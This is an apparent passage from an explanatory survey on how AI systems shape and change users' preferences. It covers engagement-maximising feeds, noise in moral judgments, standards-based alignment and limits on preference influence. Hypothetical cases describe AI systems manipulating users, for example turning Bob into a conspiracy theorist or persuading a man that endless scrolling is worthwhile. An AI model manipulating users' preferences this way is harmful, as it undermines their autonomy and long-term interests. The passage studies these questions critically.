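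The platform observes only that users now view ten items instead of five, so it can't tell which change it has made. If it makes the last feed any more compulsive, users will suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only *p*, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. But if more compulsive content is also more valuable to the reflective self, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point, so they don't conclude that appeals to impulse are always harmful.

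The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, much as O'Donoghue and Rabin judge procrastination by long-run utility. The result depends on this assumption. If we credited the impulsive self with one unit of enjoyment for each of the five extra items, that enjoyment would cancel the loss from those items, and the compulsive feed would be as good as the original. So we can use the model to explain why engagement is a poor measure once we have decided which self counts, but not to make that decision.

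### Telling a changed preference from noise

Platforms could ask people what they want instead of inferring it from clicks, but people's answers vary too. *Moral Change or Noise?* shows how much answers can vary when no AI system is trying to influence them. In at least three sessions over up to two weeks, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons came up repeatedly. On average, people departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was difficult.

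Someone whose view never changed, but who answered against it at random 10% of the time, would fall within that range. Two of their answers to the same question would differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, whether the questions were ten minutes or ten days apart. If views really change, answers should differ more often as the gap grows. The researchers inferred a decision rule from each person's choices in each session, and rules from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, which is some evidence of real change.

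Many participants came to rely more heavily on the factor that mattered most to them, but it is still hard to know what kind of change this was. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have worked out through practice what they cared about. Both explanations could produce identical choices, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that users' goals can also shift over months as users age and their circumstances change. A study that follows only the users of one chatbot can't separate these changes from the chatbot's influence. The random assignment in Kirk's trial solves this problem for comparisons between versions, because ageing and random slips should affect every group about equally.

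### Standards for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that designers should stop trying to satisfy preferences directly. In their view, people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often in response to a particular situation, so it is unclear what it would mean to match someone's preferences once these change or conflict. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A system with a narrow task would follow standards for that task, while a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

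This helps with a problem that several of the objectives in the previous section could not solve. Bob's system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist and Diana's can nudge her to exercise, yet the two cases had identical numbers. Diana's system is a personal trainer, and encouraging reluctant people is part of a trainer's job, whereas spreading conspiracy theories is not part of any role that Bob's system could reasonably have. A standard can therefore distinguish the two cases without comparing how satisfied each person would be afterwards.

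It is less helpful when the role requires a judgment about the user's good. Suppose the stakeholders agree that a good assistant serves its user's long-term interests. Derek's assistant can push him towards the poet's life he wants now but will hate. It then has to determine whether his long-term interests depend on his present ambition or his later misery. The stakeholders could avoid this question with a simpler rule, such as never encouraging an ambition unless the user asks for help with it. That rule would settle what the assistant may do, but not which life would be better for Derek.

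When people negotiate standards for companion chatbots, those who have used one for a year may want warmer chatbots than people who have never tried one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards that people with different values could all accept, which may produce a fair compromise. But someone still has to decide whether the users' changed preferences are evidence of what companionship is worth or a result of the influence that the standards are supposed to control.

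### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran treat preferences as central but want designers to control how AI systems shape them. They describe layers of preferences, from momentary urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. They argue that some deliberate shaping is legitimate, since schools try to teach fairness and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. They think designers should aim for preferences to develop along a good path, within the limits on influence described in the previous section.

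Separating the layers of preference is useful because a feed can satisfy someone's urges while frustrating their goals. But one of the proposed limits concerns the amount of conflict between layers, and a system can reduce that conflict by changing either the urges or the goals. It could help a man scroll less, or it could persuade him that scrolling is a good use of his evening. Both would make his preferences more coherent, and he might endorse either result. Designers who prefer the first need a reason to give his existing goals priority over the ones he would acquire.

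Asking users more often doesn't provide that reason. Kanwal and Tran themselves note that the way people are asked helps shape their preferences. For example, patients are more likely to favour a treatment when they hear how many people survive it than when they hear how many die. A system that regularly checked whether its users endorsed their new preferences could therefore influence the answers.

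Their limit on how far preferences may move is easier to test for a group than for one person. A developer could randomly give some users a less influential version and compare the groups, as Kirk and colleagues did. Nobody can observe how a particular user would have developed without the system, and a small shift would be hard to detect if that user's answers vary by 10% anyway. Kirk's trial detected a shift of about 6 points in people's interest in AI companionship. Whether that is too much depends on how good such companionship is for the people who now want it.
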